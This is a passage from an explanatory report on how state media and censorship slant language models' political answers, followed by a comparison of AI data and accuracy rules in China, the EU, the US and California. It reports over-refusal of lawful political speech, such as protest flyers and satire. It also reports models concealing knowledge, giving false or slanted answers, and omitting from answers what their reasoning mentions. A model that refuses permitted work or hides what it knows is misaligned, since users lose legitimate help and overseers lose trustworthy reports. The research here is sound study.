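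Most of the pages counted in the 1.64 percent were not reprints and shared only some passages with the official articles, so the figure is not the share of text that the state wrote. On the other hand, the search covered only two collections, and Waight and colleagues found a higher match rate when they used the state news agency Xinhua and state television instead.

They also report that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to one. That ratio compares documents that contain matching text with documents hosted on Wikipedia's own site. The fairer figure is 12 to one, which they found by searching for Wikipedia's text in the same way as for state media.

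Companies such as OpenAI don't publish their training data, so in the second study Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state media in the companies' models. They picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it supplied the rest. The five commercial models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word. The models did at least as well on these phrases as on common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

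The models' training data therefore very probably included the official phrases. But a model that can reproduce a slogan won't necessarily repeat the slogan's message when a user asks a question in different words.

### What happens when a model reads more of it

The third study tested the effect directly. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pre-training on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

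- news articles that the government had scripted
- other news from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from similar dates
- a random sample of CulturaX without the documents that matched state-coordinated media

The researchers fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions, so differences in fine-tuning couldn't explain the results. They then asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and used GPT-4o to judge whether that version's answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government.

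After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time (50 percent would mean no change). The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. After 64,000 documents, the model trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country, not an autocracy, while the model trained on the CulturaX sample still described it as an autocracy.

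The comparison between scripted and other state-controlled news is the most useful. Both sets were in Chinese and covered similar events, so neither language nor subject explains why scripted news had the larger effect.

The size of the effect is harder to apply to a real model. In the experiment, every extra document was a scripted article. In CulturaX, 6,400 matches would be spread among about 390,000 Chinese documents, and the other documents would dilute the matches' influence. Llama was also trained on the articles at the end of its pre-training, and later text probably influences a model more than earlier text. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism. They also repeated it with Llama 3.1.

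The 80 percent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. An answer that describes the National People's Congress slightly more favourably counts the same as one that denies China is an autocracy.

### The same question in different languages

If state media in the training data affects commercial models, the models should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in both languages. The assistants read each pair in a single language, after translation, so that they wouldn't know which answer came from the Chinese prompt. They chose that answer as more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

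With AI judges, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The sixth study covered 37 countries where at least 70 percent of the main language's speakers live in the country itself. Icelandic text, for example, comes mostly from Iceland. Where the press was less free, models tended to favour the government more in the country's own language than in English. This is only a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways. But the pattern did not appear when Waight and colleagues asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it isn't just that some languages produce more flattering answers.

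Waight and colleagues have since repeated several of the studies with newer models. *Model Audit* tested nine, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and all nine still described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese. *Cross-National Audit* again found more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the official phrases.

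The methods changed between the original tests and the reruns. In the memorisation test, the newer models could write longer completions, and the scoring program looked for the phrase anywhere in them. This gave the newer models more chances to match, so part of the increase may come from the change in method. In the language tests, the researchers now drop any question that a model refuses. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the questions in the international test and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent, so the two models were scored on rather different sets of questions.

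The evidence is limited mainly because nobody can compare a commercial model with a copy trained without state media. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and consider none of their six studies decisive alone, but they argue that state media best explains the results of all six. The argument is convincing for the language gap in American models, because their developers have no obvious reason to train them to praise the Communist Party only in Chinese.

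### Two scripts for one language

*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) uses the same Chinese prompts in two scripts, because translating a question from English into Chinese can slightly change it. Simplified characters are used mostly in mainland China, and Traditional characters mostly in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The words and grammar stay the same, but many of the characters have different computer codes, so a model can associate each script with different training text.

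Ahmed and colleagues tested seven American models. They excluded Chinese models so they could measure censorship bias, the slant a model picks up from censored text, without the controls that Chinese developers add deliberately. Every prompt took the form "Tell me about [subject]". The subjects included 582 censored keywords, 500 political prisoners and, for comparison, 491 ordinary nouns.

When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese characters, ChatGPT described festivals and farming and ended by mentioning "some tense relations" with the Han majority. When asked in Traditional characters, it described surveillance, camps and genocide.

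To compare thousands of answers, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish Baidu Baike articles from Chinese Wikipedia articles. They tested it on news, where it correctly sorted 91 percent of articles from Chinese state media and the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. They also compared refusals, how opinionated the answers were, and how closely the answers associated each subject with positive or negative adjectives.

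They found evidence of censorship bias in every model, but that means a statistically significant difference on at least one test. The results with Chinese prompts were mixed:

| Test | Models with a difference on sensitive subjects | Of these, models with a difference on ordinary nouns too |
|---|---|---|
| Number of refusals | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| Strength of opinion | 4 of 7 | 2 |
| Resemblance to censored text | 4 of 7 | 1 |
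| Association with opinionated adjectives | 3 of 7 | 2 |

A difference on ordinary nouns suggests a cause other than censorship, such as regional vocabulary. The refusals are also weak evidence, because the test counted a difference in either direction, and the models refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified (7,850).

Five of the seven models still show a bias when refusals and the cases where ordinary nouns gave the same result are excluded. The other two, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, show one only when asked in English to answer in Chinese. The Claude models reversed the expected pattern on one test. The classifier labelled almost none of their Simplified Chinese answers as censored, but a substantial share of their Traditional Chinese ones.

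The effect is real in at least some American models, but it is less uniform than "every model" implies. Ahmed and colleagues caution that they can't prove the cause, because the companies keep their training data secret and the two scripts also reflect cultural differences.

### Where the model comes from matters more

Censored web text can't be the main reason that Chinese chatbots differ from American ones. Pan and Xu found a much larger gap between Chinese and American models than between Chinese and English prompts. Waight and colleagues similarly found that DeepSeek's R1 gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o did on 99 percent of prompts, in both languages.

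*Cross-Model Audit* measures the effects of model and language on one scale. It compares answers in pairs and estimates the odds that each model, in each language, gives the more favourable one. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 40 times the odds of the average model, so its answer would be more favourable than an average model's about 98 percent of the time. Its Chinese answers are more favourable than its English ones only 59 percent of the time, or odds of about 1.4 to one. The language gap is small because the English answers already use official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

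This doesn't rule out pre-training text as a cause. A Chinese company probably trains on a larger share of Chinese pages than an American one, and in the Llama experiment, training on Chinese articles affected answers in English too. But the effect was strongest in Chinese, so pre-training text alone should produce a clearly stronger slant in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek's slant is strong in both languages, which looks more like the result of fine-tuning.

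Comparing base and finished models gives more direct evidence. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to imitate the finished model's internal activity on harmless text. The trained model then matched the finished one on other subjects, but not on politically sensitive questions about China. The same procedure with Llama 2 produced no such failure. Qwen's later training therefore seems to have changed how it handles those questions, though the experiment can't establish that Alibaba intended this.

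*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature linked to Chinese government positions in both Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Such a feature could come from any stage of training, so it doesn't help separate the causes of the models' political alignment.

### Facts that the filters missed

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 models sometimes answer correctly on subjects about which they usually state falsehoods. Qiu and colleagues found R1 mentioning sensitive matters in its reasoning and leaving them out of its answer. If developers' filters had removed the banned subjects from the training data, the models wouldn't know about them.

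*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-Z1 answered all 32 English questions on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party accurately and in detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen Square. In Chinese, it refused to answer questions on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The model evidently had the information, so a lack of training data can't explain the refusals.

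The way Chinese models refuse also suggests deliberate training. They refused even the mildest factual question about Tiananmen, such as what happened there, which is consistent with having learned to avoid the subject. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more often as the wording became more provocative, which is more consistent with having learned to avoid inflammatory requests.

However, these tests mostly cover famous subjects, which thousands of foreign pages describe. A filter could miss many pages about the Tiananmen massacre and still remove the only three pages about a protest in a small town. When a Chinese model called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist, a filter may have left it with too little information about him, or the model may have made an unrelated mistake. The testing therefore shows that filters haven't erased the best-known events, but it provides little evidence about obscure ones.

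### American models also refuse

Refusals to criticise the Chinese government don't always come from Chinese controls. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions on social media content, tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). It asked the models in English to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these actively punish some criticism of the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey.

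On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about those five and 14 percent of requests about the others. The models varied a great deal:

| Model | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 percent | 59 percent |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7 percent | 35 percent |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 percent | 30 percent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 percent | 30 percent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 percent | 30 percent |
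| GPT-5.2 | 23 percent | 24 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 percent | 0 percent |

Claude refused more requests about restrictive places than either DeepSeek model, although Anthropic doesn't have to satisfy Chinese regulators. Some refusals cited the user's safety, and others cited local law. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, declined to criticise the King of Thailand because of the country's laws against insulting the monarchy. A company that trains its model to be cautious about legal and physical risks can therefore end up extending a foreign government's restrictions to users in Australia, where the Board ran its tests.

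The Board could not determine the causes. It suggests that models may learn weak associations from their training data, and that later training to shape their behaviour probably has a much stronger effect. Google's two models fit this explanation. They probably learned from much of the same web text, yet one refused nearly a third of the requests about restrictive places and the other refused none.

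DeepSeek's opinions were more distinctive than its refusals. When asked whether there were good reasons to protest against the Chinese authorities, both models said no whenever they answered. R1 gave favourable opinions of China's authorities most of the time but of Turkey's only 2 percent of the time, so it doesn't simply favour governments that restrict speech. A general policy of caution, which could explain many of Claude's refusals, wouldn't explain DeepSeek's preference for China.

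### What the data rules can account for

The slant in American models comes at least partly from official media and censorship, which shaped the Chinese web long before there were rules for chatbots. It can't come from China's data rules, because companies such as OpenAI don't have to follow them. Chinese developers also train on the Chinese web, so some of their models' slant would exist without the rules.

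The rules could add to the effect, because the filters and the required domestic sources should both give official accounts more weight, but none of these studies measures how much they add. Information about famous events survives in the models, which suggests that the filters have had limited success where foreign text is plentiful.

Fine-tuning is the best explanation for most of the refusals and ready-made answers in downloaded models. The standards regulate fine-tuning data, but the Interim Measures separately ban the outputs that fine-tuning is meant to prevent. Even if China abolished every rule on training data, a company would still have to prevent those outputs and would probably still use fine-tuning to do it. The effects of fine-tuning therefore can't all be attributed to the data rules.

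DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before the 2025 standard took effect in November, so that standard cannot have influenced the model. TC260's earlier document contained much of the same procedure and may have influenced it.

### An experiment that would isolate them

Researchers could measure the effect of the data rules by training several models from scratch, with the same design and the same original web crawl:

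| Version | Pre-training text | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full crawl | Ordinary instructions |
| B | Crawl without state-coordinated media | Ordinary instructions |
| C | Crawl filtered under the 2025 standard | Ordinary instructions |
| D | Crawl with as many random pages removed as in C | Ordinary instructions |
| E | Full crawl | Ordinary instructions and political safety examples |
| F | Crawl filtered under the 2025 standard | Ordinary instructions and political safety examples |

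Comparing A with B would show the effect of state media. Comparing C with D would show the effect of political filtering, separate from the effect of having less text. Comparing A with E would show the effect of fine-tuning. The most informative comparison for a regulator would be E with F, because it would show whether filtering the pre-training data still has an effect after a company has fine-tuned the model to give acceptable answers.

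The researchers would have to ask about both obscure and famous events, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and score knowledge, refusals and favourability separately. Otherwise a model that has no information about a protest could get the same score as one that has the information but refuses to answer.

Outsiders could use fairly small models to keep the cost down, although the results might not hold for a model the size of DeepSeek V4. They would also have to write their own keyword lists, because companies don't publish theirs. A Chinese developer could run a more realistic experiment with its own filters and safety examples.

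Even then, version B would capture only part of the effect of web censorship. Taking official articles out of a dataset doesn't restore the pages that censors deleted or supply the ones that people never dared to write.

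## Data duties in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere

Like China, the European Union and the United States want AI models to be truthful. The EU has written a rule on accurate training data for some systems, and since July 2025 the US federal government has wanted the models it buys to prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The US wording closely resembles Article 7(4) of China's Interim Measures. The three governments differ in what they expect a company to do and in what it loses if it refuses.

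### Data without errors, for a purpose

Article 10 of the EU's 2024 AI Act sets quality rules for the data used to develop "high-risk" systems. These systems are used where a mistake can seriously hurt someone, such as in sorting job applications, deciding who gets credit or examining asylum claims. Their training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it answers political questions, but a system intended to influence how people vote is.

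The rule became milder during drafting, much as China's did. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required data to be "free of errors and complete". European lawmakers later qualified this requirement, presumably because nobody could have complied with it as written.

Under Article 10, a mistake counts as an error only if it matters for the system's purpose. For example, the developer of a program that detects false claims about vaccines needs thousands of false claims to train it. These aren't errors as long as they are labelled as false, but a true claim labelled "false" would be.

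Suppose a system that helps officials examine asylum claims is trained on past cases, including some in which Uyghurs described detention in Xinjiang. Article 10 requires the developer to consider whether the records are correct and whether they represent the people the system will assess. Removing the Uyghur cases would leave a gap in the data and make the system worse at examining claims. A developer following China's 2025 standard might have to remove the same records for harming the national image, even if they were entirely true.

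An outsider with access to the data can challenge the developer by comparing the asylum records with the original files, or by measuring how often the system is wrong about a particular group. But no measurement can settle whether a text harms the national image, because that depends on what officials think of it.

Article 10 also requires developers to look for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to correct them. A model trained on a company's hiring records can learn to prefer men even if the records are accurate. The EU's decision that a model shouldn't act on that pattern is a political choice, but it concerns how a system treats job applicants and doesn't protect the government from criticism.

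None of this is binding yet. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they will now start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for the rest.

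When the duties start, most developers will assess their own systems before selling them, without an outside inspector. National authorities will be able to demand the training data afterwards. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and companies can challenge them in court.

### Europe's public summaries

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, have applied to new models since August 2025. Models already on the European market before then, which would include DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply. Article 53 requires developers, including those that release model weights as free downloads, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The Commission has had the power to fine companies that fail to do so since August 2026.

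Under Article 53, the developer fills in the Commission's template, listing the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains and describing how it removed content that is illegal in the EU, such as images of child abuse. The article doesn't require the data to be true, balanced or free of particular kinds of content. The template sets no limit on how much illegal content may remain, whereas China's rule rejects any source with more than 5 percent banned content.

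A summary of this kind would only partly reveal the political makeup of a model's training data. A filter for criticism of the Communist Party removes text that is legal in Europe, so a developer could probably leave the filter out of the answer about illegal content. The list of domains would not help a reader recognise most of the pages that repeat Chinese state media, because they are outside known government and news sites.

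South Korea has a lighter duty. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, follows the European model, according to Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), whose study for the think tank The Future of Free Speech compares AI laws in six jurisdictions. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, roughly equivalent to high-risk systems, must have a plan for explaining the system's results and giving an overview of its training data, as far as technically possible. The duty doesn't require any political position.

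### Truth-seeking and neutrality in federal purchases

President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed on 23 July 2025, sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

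Neither principle regulates training data directly, but a developer could breach both through training. The word "intentionally" considerably narrows the second, the neutrality principle. The slant towards Beijing that American models show in Chinese is probably unintended, so it wouldn't breach that principle, although a false answer could breach the first.

Agencies got their instructions in December from Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told them to request four things from every seller:

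- the policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, the system or the data
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more can ask how training affected the model's factual accuracy, what hidden instructions the model runs on and how it did on tests of political bias. It can also ask about training outside the United States, and about changes the company made to comply with the rules of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". A Chinese company would then have to report the fine-tuning it did to satisfy the CAC, and an American company would have to report changes it made to comply with Colorado's rules, since the phrase also covers state governments.

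There is no question bank, pass mark or list of statements that count as true. A purchasing official judges the model mainly from the company's own documents, and Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical material such as the model's weights. If a model breaks the principles and the company refuses to correct it, the agency can end the contract. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its purchasing staff in May.

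The guidance has some large gaps. It encourages but does not require agencies to apply the principles to national security systems. Agencies also don't need the contract terms for models under a free open-source licence, so an agency that downloaded one of Alibaba's open models would only have to do its own checks. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

A purchasing rule can still affect people who don't work for the government, because a company that sells one model to everybody may adjust it for its biggest customer. China's rules similarly affect people abroad who download Chinese models. However, the budget office also lists a cheaper option: customisable instructions on top of the model, which a company can use to change the version it sells to agencies without changing everyone else's.

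### "Truthful outputs" and the Federal Trade Commission

A second order, in December 2025, was about the states' AI laws. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* lists among the order's measures a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws and a recommendation for federal legislation. The order also required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, to explain when the federal ban on deceiving consumers overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

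FTC (2026) published a proposed answer in July, after a vote of 2 to 0. The argument goes like this:

1. AI companies have led people to expect systems that try to be accurate and do what the user asks.
2. A company that steers its system towards an ideological goal without disclosing it betrays that expectation.
3. This can count as deception, which federal law prohibits.
4. If a state law forces a company to deceive people in this way, the state law conflicts with federal law and gives way.

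The theory covers training as well as filters. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the FTC's example of a company that trains a model "surreptitiously" to correct what the developer believes are historical injustices in the facts. The theory doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by the limits of the technology. A company can also avoid liability by prominently telling users what its model is designed to do, though a sentence in the terms of service may not be enough.

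DeepSeek's R1 fits this theory better than the FTC's own example, because a user who downloads it is not told that it gives ready-made official answers. If the FTC took its proposal seriously as consumer protection, Chinese models would be an obvious place to start.

The proposal focuses on Colorado instead. In May 2026, a few weeks before its AI law was due to take effect, Colorado replaced it with a much lighter one that relies on disclosure (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough*, 2026). The FTC objects even to the new version because it could make AI companies liable when their customers use a model in a way that discriminates, and the companies might alter the model's outputs to protect themselves.

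In their reply to the FTC, the State Attorneys General (2026) agree that people want accurate AI but reject the idea that an unaltered model is unbiased. They call the removal of unlawful bias "a Feature, not a Bug". Suppose a bank's model has learned from old loan decisions and rejects reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood because the bank's staff used to. Adjusting the model makes it worse at predicting what the staff would have decided but better at predicting who repays. Whether the adjustment distorts the truth depends on what the model is for, a question Article 10 requires European developers to answer first. The attorneys general have the stronger argument here. Their argument is weaker where a state wants equal results even though the original predictions were accurate, because the adjustment then does make the model less accurate.

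The FTC accepted comments on its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) until 31 July. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final statement would only set out how the FTC reads existing law, so invalidating Colorado's law would still require a court ruling.

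### California's disclosure law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of their training data. The law covers generative AI that people in the state can use, including free services and any system released since the start of 2022. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the amount of data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

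Developers have to disclose whether they cleaned or processed the data, and why, which would be awkward for a Chinese company. The law has no general exemption for open models and applies wherever the developer is based, so a company such as DeepSeek would have to explain its filters if Californians can use its chatbot. An honest summary would mention a political filter, which is missing from the list of filters in DeepSeek's document for users.

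A company can describe its data in very general terms. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material and data from partners. The law requires a "high-level" summary, and a phrase like "we removed harmful content" might satisfy it. Readers would then learn no more about what was removed than they do from most Chinese technical papers.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop California's training data law just before it took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's complaint about a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, is too vague, and would take its property by making it reveal its sources, since rivals could learn which data to collect. California replies that the law requires companies to disclose ordinary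 facts about a product, which help people judge where a model's biases might come from. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state, arguing that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems.

In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which American courts protect less strongly than political speech, and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. The company appealed. At the hearing on 18 November, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remained in force.

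### Who decides, and who can object

| | China | European Union | US federal purchases | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Generative AI services for the public | High-risk systems and general-purpose models | Language models that agencies buy | Generative AI available to Californians |
| What the data must be like | True, accurate, objective and diverse, with banned content removed | For high-risk systems, relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | No rule for data, but the model must be truthful and neutral | No rule |
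| Who judges truth or neutrality | The company first, then the regulator | The developer first, then the authorities, and only against the system's purpose | The agency that buys the model | Nobody |
| How officials check | Safety assessment and filing before launch | Mostly the developer's own assessment, with inspections afterwards, and a public summary | Sellers' documents and users' complaints | A public summary, which the state can enforce in court |
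| Challenge in court | Possible on paper | National courts or the EU's Court of Justice | Contract appeals and federal courts | xAI's appeal is pending |

The Chinese and American federal rules look most alike in the third row, because both let a government official decide that an answer isn't truthful. Suppose a model answers that Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election, and an agency official complains that this is partisan. The company can show that the answer is correct. If the agency ends the contract anyway, the company can take the dispute to judges who don't work for the agency and keep selling the same model to everyone else in the meantime.

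A company in China whose chatbot describes Taiwan as a self-governing democracy has no comparably effective way to challenge a penalty. Chinese law lets companies sue government agencies over penalties, but the courts answer to the Communist Party. The judges would have to apply the same ban on content that harms the national image, and the accuracy of the chatbot's answer would not be a defense. The company would also need the CAC's cooperation for its next model.

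American law adds a further obstacle to political rules for AI, though a weaker one than it appears. The First Amendment generally prevents the government from favouring one opinion over another. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues explain that a law restricting speech because of its content survives only if it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and that the Supreme Court regards viewpoint discrimination as the worst kind of content restriction. If that test applies, a federal version of China's list of banned training data would almost certainly fail it.

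Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In a 2025 case against the company Character Technologies, a federal judge wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that they are at that early stage. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, and some scholars think this right is enough to protect AI output regardless of who or what produced it. Others reply that a model doesn't intend to express anything. If courts adopt the second view, American governments would have much more freedom to regulate what models learn and what they tell people.

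### A ranking of six jurisdictions

In October 2025 Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ranked the six jurisdictions by how well their laws and policies protect free expression in generative AI:

| Jurisdiction | Score | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 93.8 percent | State laws on political deepfakes |
| European Union | 91.3 percent | Broad hate speech rules and vague duties on "systemic risk" |
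| Brazil | 85.8 percent | A pending AI bill with vague definitions |
| South Korea | 70.0 percent | Strict defamation law and limits on election deepfakes |
| India | 58.5 percent | Officials' discretion to decide what is harmful |
| China | 12.0 percent | Required conformity with core socialist values |

The researchers chose the six jurisdictions partly by a Stanford ranking of countries' strength in AI, and considered geography, population, political freedom and whether a country had AI laws or was preparing them. They used international human rights law as the benchmark. For each jurisdiction, they looked at rules on elections and political speech, hate speech, defamation, explicit content and copyright, as well as policies that help people express themselves, such as support for minority languages. Outside experts wrote the chapters on Brazil, China, India and South Korea, and the think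 tank's own staff wrote those on the United States and the EU.

China is 46.5 points behind India, so small changes in scoring wouldn't move it from last place. The United States and the EU are only 2.5 points apart, and weighting hate speech laws slightly differently could reverse their order. Scores like these also turn legal judgements into numbers, so they are less precise than their decimal points suggest.

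The ranking mainly covers what models may produce, so a country could score well and still have strict rules for training data, or score poorly and have loose ones. It also predates the December 2025 order and the FTC's proposal. The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025) already warned that the American lead could shrink, mainly because of the states.

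The same researchers ranked eight chatbots, and the law of a company's home country did not reliably predict its chatbot's rank. The two Chinese models came last, as expected, but the model from Mistral, a French company, scored 45.8 percent, closer to DeepSeek's 31.5 than to the top score, 65.2 for xAI's Grok. These scores include the companies' published policies and openness about training as well as the models' answers, so Mistral's result doesn't mean that its chatbot was nearly as restrictive as DeepSeek's. It does suggest that a company's own choices matter a lot where the law leaves it free to choose.

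### The case that Western rules are drifting the same way

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, two of the researchers behind the ranking, think that democracies are moving in China's direction. In Europe, they point to the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce "systemic risks". These include negative effects on "society as a whole", a phrase about as open-ended as China's "social stability". A company unsure what the phrase covers may block lawful political speech to be safe, as critics say Chinese companies do. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama also cite national regulators in Europe who have criticised chatbots for "biased" voting advice.

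In the United States, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that the government, through the FTC, is appointing itself the judge of truth. They wrote *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Arnold & Porter expects companies to complain that the proposal doesn't clearly define "accuracy", "objectivity" and "ideological objectives". China's Interim Measures don't define accuracy or objectivity either, and officials in both countries can use the lack of clear definitions to act against answers they dislike.

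There is also some evidence about motives. Vought's guidance is mostly dry and technical, but the order behind it opens by attacking diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. Officials who work for the president who issued that order are unlikely to look equally hard for conservative and progressive bias. In a separate article from October 2025, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt accuse the White House of pressing companies to adopt its definition of acceptable viewpoints, and compare this with its treatment of broadcasters and universities.

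Political pressure can work without a formal rule. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its limits on what people could post. When a reporter asked Trump whether Meta had done this because of his threats against its chief executive, he answered, "Probably." An AI company could adjust its training data or fine-tuning for the same reason, and outsiders would find that much harder to notice than a change in a social network's published rules.

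### The case that they differ in kind

Despite these rules, a company in the United States may openly sell a model with political opinions the government dislikes. It could train a chatbot entirely on socialist newspapers, or entirely on conservative ones, and advertise it as such. The company might lose federal customers, but the purchasing order doesn't apply to its other sales, and the FTC's theory wouldn't apply either, because the company would have told users what they were getting. European law would generally allow such a chatbot too, though it bans some content that is legal in the United States, such as incitement to hatred.

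In China, a warning or other disclosure doesn't make a chatbot that supports Taiwan's independence legal. A company also needs its filing before it can offer the service to the public. No Western rule described here requires a government to approve a general chatbot's politics before release.

Disclosure rules such as California's require a company to describe its training data but not to change it. The descriptions can help readers decide whether to trust the model, though California's summaries may turn out to be too vague to be much help. China's rules for public chatbots require the company to change the data, and the records of what it removed go to assessors.

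Courts have also overruled governments. A federal judge struck down California's restrictions on political deepfakes because they violated the First Amendment. xAI has been in a dispute with California over the company's training data for a year, and has continued to offer Grok.

This second case is stronger under the rules as they stand in late 2026. The vague European duties on systemic risk could most easily turn political, and they deserve the criticism. But Article 10 ties accuracy to a purpose, and developers have a way out of the American federal tests that China doesn't offer: they can give up one customer, the federal government, or disclose the slant.

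Courts give much less protection against the sort of pressure Trump hinted at in Meta's case. A company can challenge a fine or a cancelled contract, but if it quietly retrains its model to stay on good terms with the White House, a judge has no official decision to review and the company has no wish to complain.
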